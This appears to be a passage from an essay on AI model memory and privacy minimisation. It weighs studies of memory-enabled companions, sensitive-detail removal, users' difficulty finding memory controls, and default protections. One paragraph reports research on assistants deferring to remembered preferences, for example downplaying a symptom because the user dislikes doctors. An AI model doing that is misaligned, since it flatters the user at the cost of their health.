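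There is less evidence from people's own lives. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 participants an emotional support companion with memory for 14 days. Over 1,093 sessions, participants rated its guided conversations as increasingly helpful, and they valued its recall of earlier experiences. But everyone had the version with memory, so the ratings might have risen because people learned how to use the companion or because those with little interest used it less. When the companion forgot a correction or repeated old advice, participants found its support less suited to them.

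Some sensitive details seem to add nothing to an answer and may make it slightly worse. Liu and colleagues removed one sensitive statement at a time from their prompts and had a model grade the answers before and after. When a user wanted a concrete task done, removing details about other people lowered the score by 14.25 points, but removing health details raised it by 0.19. When a user wanted information, removing financial details raised it by 0.56. Gains that small could be noise.

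Stored preferences can do harm even when they are accurate. Hannoon and colleagues describe models that defer to a remembered preference when they should give independent advice. For example, an assistant that has noted that the user dislikes doctors might play down a symptom that needs medical attention. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, test whether models set preferences aside when they write to third parties, since a user who enjoys jokes in chat may not want one in a letter to the tax office.

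None of these studies compares assistants with and without memory for the same people over months of ordinary use. Companies that run assistants could make that comparison. Without it, nobody can say what t should be for a typical user, or how much worse an assistant would become if it no longer had its users' health information.

### Defaults and the user's burden

Critics of minimisation can object that it leaves users to decide what the assistant needs before they ask a question, then check afterwards what it has kept. Zhou and colleagues' results support the objection, since even advanced models are bad at guessing which details matter, and users would have to make the same guess with less knowledge of how models work.

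Most people don't find the controls either. When Xu and colleagues asked 15 participants to deal with information they didn't want remembered, only three found the memory page in the ordinary version. Seven asked the assistant to forget the information, which may not remove anything.

Default protections spare users much of the work of managing what an assistant remembers. FENCE, for example, protects what a user shares even if they aren't thinking about memory. Article 25 of the GDPR similarly requires companies to process, by default, only the data necessary for each specific purpose.

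But somebody has to choose the default, and a company that gains from a fuller record is not neutral. A strict default also burdens the people who benefit most from memory. A user with a chronic illness might have to explain it in every new chat, a loss that wouldn't show up in an average. FENCE's participants also disagreed about what they wanted. One thought of the assistant as a stranger and didn't mind it knowing facts that any stranger could see, while another wanted it to get to know them a little.

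The best default therefore depends on how much trouble it is to ask again. For a restaurant booking, the assistant can ask whether anyone has dietary needs and get an answer in a few words, so storing a record of the ulcer saves very little. For a question about painkillers, an assistant without that record has to ask about stomach problems before it recommends anything, as a good pharmacist would. Leaving health out of memory unless the user opts in does little harm if developers can make the assistant ask reliably, but otherwise some users will be safer with the record. Anthropic's choice to leave health out of Claude's memory files by default seems right for most people, provided that Claude asks.

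A default is also the only form of minimisation that can protect the cousin, who has no settings to change. If the assistant keeps other people's health information out of its memory unless there is a clear reason to store it, the cousin is protected even without knowing that the assistant exists.
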